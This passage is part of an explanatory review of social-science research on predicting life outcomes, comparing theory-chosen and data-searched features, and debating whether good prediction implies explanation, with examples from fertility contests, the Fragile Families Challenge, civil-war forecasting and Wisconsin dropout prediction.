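| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

The language model's main advantage was timing. When it predicted the right event, it also predicted the right age 57% of the time, compared with 26% for XGBoost. This is a substantial gain, but predicting the next event is often easier than predicting a child's grades six years ahead. The end of military service, for instance, almost always follows its start. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a benchmark model with a few features chosen by an expert, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy a good small model would have lost.

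In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned Dutch register data on six million people into written summaries and trained a language model to predict who would have a child. The model beat a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved further when the summaries included predictions from a more conventional model based on decision trees. That improvement suggests that the language model had missed some of what the decision-tree model found in the same records.

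More realistic tests could favour simple models. In both studies of the American families, the training and test cases came from the same group of children, born within about two years of each other. An agency has to predict outcomes for people born later, when some patterns will have changed. The mathematical work by Lin, Hou and colleagues, described earlier, implies that flexible models can lose more accuracy than linear ones when patterns change.

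Cantrell and colleagues have held back half of the families in their sample and plan to run the final procedure on them once, after peer review. This will test whether the results hold for other families in the same survey. A broader test would use registers as well as surveys, include the newest models, and score all the models on people born later than those in the training data. The benchmark should use three or four features chosen by someone who knows the outcome well, because a weak benchmark gave misleading results for height.

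Such a test should also vary the number of training cases. If skill kept rising as the sample grew, the smaller samples would have been too small to reveal patterns that simple models miss. A skill of 0.10 or more over a good benchmark, across a sizeable share of outcomes, would mean that researchers who choose small models are giving up substantial accuracy. If skill stayed near zero even with a million people and detailed records of their lives, small samples could no longer explain the low skill.

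## Does theory choose features better than a search through the data?

Features that researchers choose from theory usually predict about as well as features an algorithm finds by searching the data. Theory has been more clearly useful earlier, when researchers decide what to measure.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* reports the results of a 2024 contest, Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer). In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a survey to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They had more than 30,000 features from 2020 or earlier, but knew the outcome for only 987 people. The organisers scored their predictions for another 395. In the second phase, twelve teams did the same task with government registers, which gave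 them about four million people to learn from. The registers cover jobs, income, addresses and family ties. The survey also asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children.

In the survey, 22% of people had a child in those years, so a model that predicted no births would have been right 78% of the time. The organisers therefore scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted new parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual new parents whom the model identified.

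F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 of 1, and F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Among 1,000 people like those in the survey, about 220 would have a child. The best model would predict a child for about 160 people, and about 145 of those predictions would be correct. Its precision is 0.91, its recall 0.66 and its F1 0.76.

| Model | Data | F1 | R² |
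|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Survey | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Stated intentions to have children | Survey | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Demographic benchmark | Survey | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Demographic benchmark | Registers | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The demographic benchmark was a logistic regression on age, gender, partnership status, education and a feature combining whether people had children with the age of the youngest. F1 understates how well it did. Calculating F1 requires a cut-off for turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, and several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the highest score, while the benchmarks used 50%. R² needs no cut-off, and the register benchmark's R² was almost half that of the best register model.

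The intentions benchmark was harder to beat, and only 38% of the models submitted for the survey beat it. It used two questions: whether people thought they would have more children, and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. One version took the answers literally, separating people who hoped for a child within three years from everyone else, and had an R² of 0.26. The better version used the data to estimate how often people with each answer went on to have a child, and had an R² of 0.38. People who hoped for a child in three years' time had one much less often than people who hoped for one within a year or two.

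### What to ask and what to keep

Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the survey models without any questions about intentions. The score of the winning model, which used 86 features its team picked by hand, fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The score of a model that started from all the available answers since 2017 fell from 0.71 to 0.54, even though it still had thousands of other answers to draw on.

The registers do not record people's intentions either, and their size did not make up for this. When a survey model and a register model predicted births for the same held-out people from the survey, the survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09 and the register model 0.12. The survey model was trained on fewer than 2,000 people, and the register model on more than 2,000 times as many. The survey model may have had a slight advantage because its training cases came from the same panel as the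 test cases.

Theories of fertility give intentions a prominent role, so this result supports using theory to decide what a survey should ask. An algorithm can only select from the questions that were asked. The support is modest, though, because most people could guess that it helps to ask whether someone is planning a baby. The answers may also summarise other influences, such as what people expect a child to cost, without showing what those influences are.

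*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* reports a similar result from comparing people's ratings of their own satisfaction with a long list of standard features, including income, education, marital status and number of children. In Britain, a single rating predicted whether people would later move home slightly better than the whole list did (0.177 against 0.173 on the paper's measure of predictive power). In Australia, the list predicted this better (0.220 against 0.195).

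Once the survey contained questions about intentions, algorithms found them easily. The team that started from all the answers reported that its model relied on them. Other teams reached nearly the same accuracy with very different numbers of features:

- Ten features, including age, health, income and intentions, scored 0.72. When the team added more, partly with the help of an automatic search, its score fell to 0.68.
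- Two hundred features that an algorithm chose because they best predicted people's intentions also scored 0.72.
- More than 1,000 features from an automatic search scored 0.72 as well. The researcher had hoped to discover unknown influences on births, but reported that the selected features revealed none.

The winning team's first entry used 66 hand-picked variables and scored only 0.68. The team then tripled its training data by treating earlier years as extra cases, and added answers from people's partners, including the partners' own intentions. So its knowledge of the subject helped it build new features as well as choose existing ones. But the test included only 395 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the winning score ran from 0.68 to 0.83, so the contest can't show that 86 well-chosen features are better than 1,000 found by a search.

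The same team won on the register data, with about 100 hand-picked features and an F1 of 0.59. A neural network first trained on 19 million life histories scored 0.57, as did a model with hundreds of extra features describing people's neighbours, relatives and colleagues. With over a million test cases, these small differences are unlikely to be chance. However, the comparison favoured theory, because the organisers had chosen 108 variables, mostly from research on fertility, and given them to every team.

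Neither method found all the useful features. Adding the register model's predictions to a survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the registers contained information that the survey lacked. Sivak and colleagues also simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and the biological chances of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. A model given age, partnership and intentions reached an F1 of between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. Some of the gap between that range and 0.76 may come from unmeasured features, and some may come from other chance events, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

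### Four features against ten thousand

In the Fragile Families Challenge, a four-feature benchmark did almost as well as the best entries. The Challenge also produced direct comparisons between theory and search. *When 4 ≈ 10,000* (McKay, 2019) describes a logistic regression with four features that came second at predicting whether a child's main carer had lost a job. The winner combined several algorithms and used all of the more than 10,000 available features. McKay built features from theory, including a measure of shame about hardship, and used earlier values of the outcomes.

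Ahearn and Brand (2019), in *Predicting Layoff among Fragile Families*, built three logistic regressions from research on job loss. The best of them placed second for this outcome, but the ranking means little because the entries were so close together. Its mean squared error was 0.164, compared with 0.162 for the winning entry and 0.167 for guessing the average. The theory-based model's R² was about 0.02, and the winner's was 0.03.

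Ahearn and Brand had expected a low score, because layoffs usually depend more on the economy and the employer than on the worker. But they could not tell from theory which of their own models would do best. They had tailored the second to research on single mothers, since most of the carers were mothers, and it did worst. Their first, more general model did best, though again by very little. Research also suggested that how long people had been in their current job would matter, but the survey did not include this.

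Theory did less well on some other outcomes. McKay's model of material hardship, a random forest with 25 features, came seventh, and a similar approach to predicting grit overfitted. The winning entry on hardship let an algorithm choose the features. But searching the data did not guarantee good predictions either. In *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues report that their predictions for the three outcomes they won were at most 20% better than guessing the average.

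Rankings like these compare whole entries, which differ in much more than their features. In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) ran a fairer test by keeping the type of model the same and changing the features. They contacted 786 researchers who had published work on the survey, and 104 took part. They also recruited 700 members of the public. Each participant saw pairs of possible influences, such as two aspects of family life, and chose the one they thought would better predict an outcome. Participants could also suggest new influences. The votes covered 68 broad concepts, which the team matched to 271 features.

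The researchers used the votes in two ways. First, they discarded every feature outside the 271, which made the predictions worse. They called this their clearest result. Second, they kept the other features and relaxed the regularisation penalty in their models for features that had won more votes. A feature that won every comparison had no penalty.

Using the votes as a guide made almost no difference. Compared with the benchmark, models that ignored the votes reduced squared error by an average of 5.39%, against 5.29% for models that used experts' votes and 5.25% for those that used the public's. The ranking also depended on how the researchers combined the six outcomes. By median error, the best approach kept all the features and used the experts' votes, largely because the model without votes did very badly on job loss.

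Filippova and colleagues tested human judgement more than social theory. Participants compared influences two at a time, which doesn't show whether the highest-ranked ones work well together. Ten measures of poverty might all rank highly and still contain little more information than two of them. A theory can specify which influences are distinct. Still, social scientists often begin by discarding most of a dataset, and this experiment suggests that doing so loses some accuracy.

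A looser selection may avoid that loss. In *Friend Request Pending*, Roberts (2019) fitted 124 models of school grades automatically, then read the survey's codebooks and research on student success and picked 3,694 features by hand. Refitting the ten best models with these features improved most of them, but not the best one. Her selection left out more than two-thirds of the dataset, but it was still far too long for anyone to interpret.

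### How lasso chooses features

The usual tool for an automatic search is lasso, a form of regularisation that can remove features altogether. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … )

where |b₁| is the size of the first coefficient, ignoring its sign. The analyst sets λ, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on cases left out of the fitting. A larger λ leads to smaller coefficients and fewer features.

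Lasso removes a feature when including it would reduce the squared error by less than it would increase the penalty. Suppose the outcome and the features are standardised, the features are uncorrelated, and r is a feature's correlation with the outcome. As the feature's coefficient starts to rise from zero, the squared error falls at a rate of 2r and the penalty rises at a rate of λ. If 2r is smaller than λ, the coefficient stays at zero. Otherwise lasso shrinks it from r to r − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, features with correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 get coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and zero.

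The same arithmetic shows why the choice between correlated features can be arbitrary, as Radford and Joseph objected. Suppose parents' income and parents' education have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with a child's grades in the population. In one sample, the correlation with grades happens to be 0.41 for income and 0.39 for education. With λ at 0.2, lasso gives income a coefficient of 0.31. Education's correlation with what income leaves unexplained is then 0.39 − 0.95 × 0.31, or about 0.096. This is just below the threshold of 0.1, so lasso drops education.

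In another sample the correlations might be 0.39 for income and 0.41 for education, and lasso would keep education and drop income. Either model would have an R² of about 0.15 in the population. Whether a researcher writes a paper about income or education might therefore depend on which sample they happened to draw.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess showed this with real data in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017). They used lasso to predict the value of American homes from 150 features, such as the number of rooms. They divided the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate model to each. Every model left out more than half of the features, but few features were consistently kept or left out across the models. The models' R² barely varied.

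Other methods of searching the data may give similar results. *Variable Selection and Parameter Tuning for BART Modeling in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2019) compared lasso with three alternatives on the American families and found only minimal differences. When models are about equally accurate, as in any Rashomon set, accuracy can't show which list of features contains the causes.

A feature list based on theory has the advantage of staying the same from one sample to the next, but it can be consistently wrong. It also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. In an ordinary regression with both income and education, a correlation of 0.95 between them makes the standard error of each coefficient about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A theorist who includes both may therefore be unable to tell their effects apart.

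### Forecasting civil wars

Political scientists have argued about whether a theory-based model can forecast better than one whose features come from a search through the data. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, tried to predict the outbreak of civil war over the next month or six months. Their features came from theories about how conflicts escalate, and were counts of events in news reports, such as demands, repression and low-level violence. They reported that this small model forecast better than models that used many more kinds of event without a theory to select them, and better than models based on slow-changing national characteristics such as wealth.

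In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) re-examined the analysis behind the escalation model. They argued that it contained several mistakes and that its main result depended on an unusual way of calculating AUC. With the standard calculation, several models not based on theory did better than the escalation model.

AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for risk scores, is also the area under a curve. For every possible alarm threshold, the curve shows the share of outbreaks a model would catch and the share of peaceful cases that would set off a false alarm. The standard curve rises in steps, one for each outbreak, but Blair and Sambanis had fitted a smooth curve with an assumed mathematical form. With thousands of outbreaks, the two methods would normally give similar areas, but civil wars are rare. If a test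 contains ten outbreaks, and one of them moves from being ranked above 20% of peaceful cases to above 90%, AUC rises by 0.07. With so few outbreaks, the assumed shape of the curve can change which model scores highest.

Blair and Sambanis replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021) that the other criticisms were wrong or unimportant, and that using the stepped curve was itself a subjective choice. They added more measures and tests, and concluded that their model did at least as well as the alternatives.

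The dispute weakened the original claim. The ranking reverses when the curve is no longer smoothed, so it is poor evidence that theory forecasts better. But the small model stayed competitive with much larger ones, and a reader can more easily see what it relies on. Identifying a clear winner would probably require many more outbreaks than one test period contains, or a set of forecasts with a scoring method that both sides agreed on in advance.

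### Causal features in new populations

Theory could also help when researchers apply a model to a new population. The argument is that causes should keep their effects across populations, while other correlations may not hold. For example, earnings may be correlated with home ownership in one country but hardly at all in another where most people rent. A model restricted to causes would then lose less accuracy in the new population.

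Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They collected 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each, they could train a model on one population and test it on another. They used existing knowledge to decide which features were causes of the outcome, then compared models that used only those features with models that used all the features.

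In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate than the causal models, both in the original population and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the move to the new population. The result held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in how they had classified the features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data chose features that did no better.

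The earlier example about earnings helps to explain why causal features rarely predict best. Suppose that parental income raises earnings, that higher earnings lead to home ownership, and that parents don't help with deposits. Parental income alone gives an R² of 0.36. Adding home ownership, a consequence of earnings, raises it to 0.70. If researchers then apply both fitted models in a country where the same rise in earnings leads to only half as much extra home ownership, the larger model's R² falls to 0.47, still above the causal model's 0.36. The causal model does better only if the link between earnings and home ownership falls below about a third of its original strength. If the link disappears, the larger model's R² is 0.10.

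Two later papers question how far the result extends. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues (2025) attribute it to unmeasured confounders that change between populations. Features that aren't causes can then improve predictions by standing in for those confounders. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular tests of this kind don't include changes large enough to make misleading correlations harmful, so they could not reveal an advantage for causal features even if one existed.

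Under both arguments, Nastl and Hardt's practical finding still holds for populations that differ as much as theirs did. A modeller who only wants accurate predictions in a neighbouring region has little reason to drop features because they aren't causes. Radford and Joseph's case for using causal knowledge to estimate effects also still holds, because using a feature like home ownership for that purpose gives wrong answers however well it predicts.

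### A fairer contest

A better test would compare theory and search on equal terms. Several independent teams of specialists would each choose ten features for each of many outcomes, and write down their reasons before seeing any results. An algorithm would choose ten features from the same dataset, and the organisers would fit the same types of model to every list. They would then repeat the test with 50 features.

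The contest should also include lists chosen by members of the public. In Filippova and colleagues' experiment, the experts' votes were hardly more useful than the public's. If that happened again, any advantage the experts had over the algorithm would come from common sense rather than social theory.

Varying the number of training cases would show when theory is worth using. With 500 cases, an algorithm will often select features that are related to the outcome only by chance, so specialists should have their largest advantage there. With a million cases, the algorithm should make few such mistakes, and it would be more surprising if the specialists still did better. The organisers should also score the models on people born later and on people in another country, because features that predict well in one survey may not predict well in another.

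The test sample would have to be much larger than PreFer's. The margin of error on the winning survey score was about ±0.075, and reducing it to ±0.02 would take around 5,500 people. Fewer might be enough to compare two models on the same people, since both will tend to miss the same cases.

Researchers could test the choice of questions separately. They could randomly give half of a survey's respondents 20 new questions proposed by theorists and the other half 20 questions from existing surveys, then compare how well each set of answers predicted what happened to people. To test causal claims, they would need outcomes for which an experiment had already measured an effect. They could then check whether an ordinary regression came closer to the experimental result with controls chosen by specialists or by an algorithm.

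## Does a model that predicts well explain, and must an explanation predict?

A model that predicts well can still be wrong about causes, as the pneumonia model was about asthma. Researchers can also be right about a cause and still predict any one person's outcome badly. Most researchers accept both points but disagree about how far to trust an explanation whose predictions no one has tested.

### When a false model predicts better than the true one

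A model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that has the right equation. Shmueli shows why by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the researcher knew the true equation. Bias comes from misspecification, and is how far off the model's predictions would be on average if the researcher refit it to many samples. Estimation variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict it tries to minimize total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

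Suppose that children's grades depend on their mother's education, x₁, and their family's income, x₂:

grade = b₁x₁ + bx₂ + noise

Both features are standardised, and r is the correlation between them. The noise has variance σ², and the researcher has data on n children. Dropping income from the model has two effects:

- It adds b²(1 − r²) to the squared error. The coefficient on education picks up some of income's effect, because the two features are correlated, and this is the part it can't pick up.
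- It saves about σ²/n, because the researcher has one coefficient fewer to estimate.

The smaller model therefore predicts better roughly when

b²(1 − r²) < σ²/n

Shmueli gives a general version for any number of omitted features, which she credits to Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). With 100 children and σ equal to 1, dropping income improves predictions when b is below 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated, or below 0.17 if their correlation is 0.8. With 10,000 children, these limits fall to 0.01 and 0.017. Leaving out a true cause is most likely to improve predictions when the sample is small, the outcome is noisy and the features are correlated, which is common in social surveys.

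Suppose the true coefficient on income is 0.1, income and education have a correlation of 0.8, and the sample has 100 children. Dropping income adds 0.0036 to the squared error but removes 0.01, so the smaller model predicts better. Its coefficient on education is too high by 0.08 on average. In a single sample, that coefficient still tends to be closer to the truth than the larger model's, because the correlation between income and education makes the larger model's estimates imprecise. Averaging the results of a hundred such studies would cancel out most of the larger model's error, but the smaller model's coefficient would still be 0.08 too high. Anyone who read the smaller model as an explanation would also wrongly conclude that income makes no difference.

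A model that predicts better isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Sailors navigated until fairly recently by Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre. Shmueli treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as separate dimensions and wants researchers to report both. She adds that parsimony depends on the task, since a model may be more complicated than an explanation needs to be but still as simple as good prediction allows.

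### Explanations that only feel right

The omission rule shows that better predictions do not make a model true. Duncan Watts is more worried about explanations that make no predictions at all. In *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014), he argues that sociologists often accept an explanation because it makes sense to them. They imagine themselves in someone's position, find aims and beliefs that would make the behaviour reasonable, and treat these as its causes. This works fairly well in everyday life, where people deal with those they know and soon find out when they have guessed wrong. Sociologists more often apply it to strangers, crowds and past events, where nothing corrects their wrong guesses.

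To show why crowds are a particular problem, Watts uses a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which each person joins a riot once the number of others rioting reaches that person's threshold. Suppose a crowd of 100 has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person riots alone, because nobody else will join a riot of one. The average threshold has barely changed, but an observer would probably describe the first crowd as angry and the second as peaceful.

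In a later reply to critics, Watts compares two ways of explaining the success of the Beatles. A data scientist might collect the features of every band and fit a model that explains a third of the variation in album sales. It might show that bands do better with a single star, which the Beatles didn't have. A historian might mention the band's musical background in Liverpool, newly affluent young Americans, and a country in mourning for President Kennedy. The second account is far more satisfying, but nobody can observe what would have happened without these conditions. People can only imagine it, using the same imagination that produced the explanation.

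Watts concludes that explanations of unique events can't be causal. This goes too far, because a single case sometimes contains evidence about what would have happened otherwise. When Charles's mother stopped him from doing his schoolwork in the basement, his grades recovered. Something else may have changed in the same term, but this was still a rough test of the family's explanation, and no such test was possible for the story about President Kennedy.

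Watts's remedy is to build an explanation from some cases and check whether it correctly predicts a case not used to build it. He thinks many sociologists reject this because they define prediction too narrowly. A prediction can be about probabilities, so a theory of divorce need not name the couples who will separate. It can be about the past, as long as the researcher did not use the same data to form the explanation. And it can be about a general pattern, such as whether incomes become more unequal when people copy one another's choices.

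In Watts's view, an explanation must pass this test, but passing is not sufficient, because a confounder can make a feature with no effect predict well in every new sample. The test is more useful for ruling out explanations that fit only the cases that inspired them.

Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), distinguish two things people call understanding: the feeling of having made sense of something, and success in accounting for what researchers observe. Either can occur without the other. In a study of 50,000 mobile phone users, people were at their most-visited location 70% of the time in any given hour. A rule that predicts people will be at their usual location is therefore right 70% of the time, but it doesn't explain why they go there.

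Hofman and colleagues also want researchers to judge accuracy against the best that is achievable, as the completeness measure described earlier does. They imagine a "skill world", where quality determines which songs or posts succeed, so a researcher who could measure quality would predict success almost perfectly. In a "luck world", even a perfect model could do little better than predict average success for everything. A theory that accounts for 10% of the variation misses most of what could be predicted in the skill world, but may be as accurate as any theory can be in the luck world.

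### Seeing a situation as the participants see it

Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, defend the kind of explanation that Watts distrusts. Sociologists use *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, to mean making sense of an action from the point of view of the person who performs it. Turco and Zuckerman accept that this isn't enough to establish a cause, but they reply that Watts hasn't shown that it is unhelpful or that explanations without it avoid the same problems. An analyst with no sense of why people act can overfit too, and has only the statistical results as a guide.

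Their best example is a famous series of experiments in social psychology. Researchers divided people into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and found that they favoured members of their own group. Many psychologists concluded that merely belonging to a category makes people biased. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues instead considered what the participants knew. Everyone knew who was in which group, and that the others knew it too, but almost nothing else about one another. A sensible person might therefore expect others to cooperate within the groups, and worry that failing to cooperate would earn them a bad reputation.

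The two explanations lead to different predictions. If mere membership causes the bias, it should persist when people know their own group but the others don't. If people are responding to what they expect of one another, the bias should disappear. In the experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues, the bias disappeared.

Watts answers that he never meant to rule out using this kind of thinking to generate explanations. He objects only when researchers also use it to evaluate them. The Yamagishi experiments fit this distinction. Imagining the participants' situation suggested the new explanation, but the reason to believe it is that its prediction came true and the older theory's failed.

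Another of Turco and Zuckerman's examples is less convincing. They compare Granovetter's model, in which an activity only becomes more attractive as others join, with one in which people lose interest once it becomes too popular. They think a researcher can choose between the two by imagining being in the participants' position. They expect the first model to apply to contributions to a public good and the second to fashions, because people want to stand out. Watts points to mathematical work in which public goods can produce either pattern. For example, residents might join a park clean-up once enough others have signed up to make it worthwhile, but stay at home if so many have signed up that the park will be clean without them. The pattern depends on how much each extra volunteer adds, so a researcher has to measure that to choose between the models.

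The remaining dispute is about the future of sociology. Watts expects that as testing becomes routine, researchers will have to give up many satisfying explanations and admit that they can't answer questions such as why the Beatles succeeded. Turco and Zuckerman expect the explanations that survive to make better sense of what people do.

### Four kinds of research

Some of these arguments come from judging one kind of research by the aims of another. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Watts, Athey and colleagues, 2021) classifies research by how far it tries to identify and estimate causal effects and how far it tests predictions of outcomes. Combining these two dimensions gives four kinds of research, which questions about eviction can illustrate.

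| | Does not test predictions | Tests predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not estimate causal effects | Description: how do eviction rates differ between districts? | Prediction: which tenants will landlords evict next year? |
| Estimates causal effects | Explanation: did a rent subsidy reduce evictions? | Integration: how many evictions will there be in a second city if it adopts the subsidy? |

Watts and colleagues want more research of the last kind, which they call integrative modelling. Suppose a careful study finds that a subsidy reduced the yearly eviction rate in one city from 8% to 6%. A researcher could then forecast a fall from 10% to 7.5% in a second city, on the theory that the subsidy prevents a quarter of evictions wherever it is introduced. If the rate there fell only to 9.5%, the first study could still be right about the first city, but the theory would have to include another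 cause, such as landlords in the second city raising rents to capture the subsidy.

### Explaining segregation without forecasting a city

A model can be valuable as an explanation without forecasting any particular outcome. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, developed around 1970. Its simulated residents belong to two groups and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Schelling found that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even when everyone would be content in a mixed one.

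A simplified version shows how this happens. Two streets each have ten households, five from group A and five from group B. A household is content if at least 40% of the households on its street, including itself, belong to its group. Two A households on the first street then swap homes with two B households on the second, for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. The first street now has three A households and seven B, and the second has the reverse, so the minority on each street is below 40%. Those six households swap homes too, and the streets are completely segregated, although every household would have accepted being in a minority of 40%.

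If only one pair had swapped at the start, each street would have had a four-to-six split and nobody else would have moved. Whether a street becomes segregated can therefore depend on one family's change of job, and the model can't forecast which streets will. But it does make conditional predictions, which are predictions in Watts's broad sense. For instance, if people would accept a 30% share, the same two swaps would leave both streets mixed. To test such predictions, researchers could ask people what mix they would accept and then see who moves when their street changes.

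Schelling's model also leaves out house prices, and discrimination by landlords and lenders. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* notes that an idealised model can explain if its falsehoods don't matter for the case. A Newtonian model that treats a falling object as a single point and ignores air resistance works well enough for a cannonball, but not for a feather. In a city where lenders refused mortgages to one group, leaving out discrimination would matter a great deal. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could be enough to produce segregation, but finding out whether they did so in a particular city requires studying that city.

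A simulation fitted to real data may also give the right outcomes without identifying the process behind them. In *Social Physics*, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) make this point about simulations fitted to market prices, where many different combinations of settings produce the same pattern of price changes.

Language models have made the problem more pressing. Instead of writing explicit rules, a modeller can now describe each simulated resident in a few sentences and let a language model decide what that person does. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) reviewed early work of this kind in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. They found that researchers often treated evidence that individual agents behaved believably as support for claims about how whole societies work. They borrow the example of a slide rule, which gives the right answers to multiplication problems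 by adding lengths on two logarithmic scales, though few people multiply that way in their heads.

Language-model agents in Schelling's model might separate into two groups because each acts on a mild preference for similar neighbors, or because the language model learned from its training text that cities are segregated. Both causes could produce the same map. But if a council used the simulation to find out whether more tolerant residents would stay mixed, agents acting on a preference might respond correctly, while agents reproducing the learned pattern might separate anyway.

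Zhao and colleagues ask modellers to define the pattern they want to explain and state which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process. They hold that a simulation can't be used to test interventions unless its mechanism corresponds to the real one. A modeller could still compare a simulation's forecasts with the results of many randomised experiments that were not in its training data. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the simulation for similar interventions, even if nobody knew how it worked, but a weaker reason to trust it for an intervention unlike any in the experiments.

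### Predicting who will drop out of school

Schools already use predictions to decide whom to help, and a study from Wisconsin assesses the accuracy of such predictions separately from their effect. Since 2012, the state has predicted whether pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 will finish high school on time. The system uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, and labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether those pupils finished on time.

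| Risk label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate | about 6% | 83% |
| High | about 11% | under 70% |

The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with the poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. The contrast is partly due to the choice of measure. The graduation rates in the table imply an R² of only about 0.12 for the three labels, because most pupils graduate whatever their label. Hofman and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter. With the same data and model, a researcher could call the predictions extremely accurate by one measure or, by another, report that 60% of the variation was unexplained.

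The system also ranked some groups unfairly. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils scored around 0.35 and others closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped the white pupils before the others, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-off for high risk. Pupils just below and just above it were almost the same, but only those below it got the high-risk label and priority for help. A jump in graduation at the cut-off would therefore be an effect of the label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The system may have helped a good deal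 or not at all, and the estimates apply only to pupils near the cut-offs.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school, its district and the surrounding community, such as average test scores and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk from about 40,000 outside the training data. Of those selected by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected by the model without individual features.

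If 4,400 of 40,000 pupils (11%) were selected using the full model, about 1,716 of them would be pupils who did not graduate on time. The school-based model would find about 1,408, and random selection about 440. Most of the gain over random selection therefore comes from knowing which school a child attends. This reflects how divided the state is, with five of its more than 500 high schools accounting for a tenth of all its dropouts.

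Perdomo and colleagues argue that the gap between 61% and 68% makes no practical difference. Their argument assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of points. If the increase is five points, either list leads to 220 more graduates. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, the full model's list would lead to about 215 more graduates and the school-based list to 176. However, pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. The study doesn't show which assumption is right.

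A school-based list also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not on the list. But the list needs much less data, teachers and parents can understand it, and it suits measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes.

Neither model explains why pupils drop out. School features predict graduation partly because poor families live in the same districts, so the school-based model can't show what would happen if a child changed schools or a school had more money.

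*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a programme that used data to guide student advising did raise graduation rates, by seven points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. The paper also mentions a pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programmes for unemployed people. Even a correct prediction has no effect unless somebody acts on it and has something useful to offer. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that Wisconsin's schools had too little guidance and money to turn the labels into effective help.

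### Understanding without prediction

Social scientists had used the Fragile Families survey in hundreds of studies and believed they had learned a good deal from it, yet 160 teams could not use the same data to predict the children's lives well. In their report on the Challenge, Salganik and colleagues offered three ways to make sense of this:

- Researchers understand the life course poorly, if the ability to predict is the right measure of understanding.
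- Prediction is the wrong measure, because researchers can also gain understanding by describing groups accurately or estimating causal effects.
- Researchers' understanding is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives are so hard to predict.

Garip argues in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (2020) that researchers who can't forecast each child's grades may still describe racial differences in school performance or estimate how education affects earnings. Even with perfect forecasts, they would still want to know which mechanisms were at work and what would happen if someone intervened.

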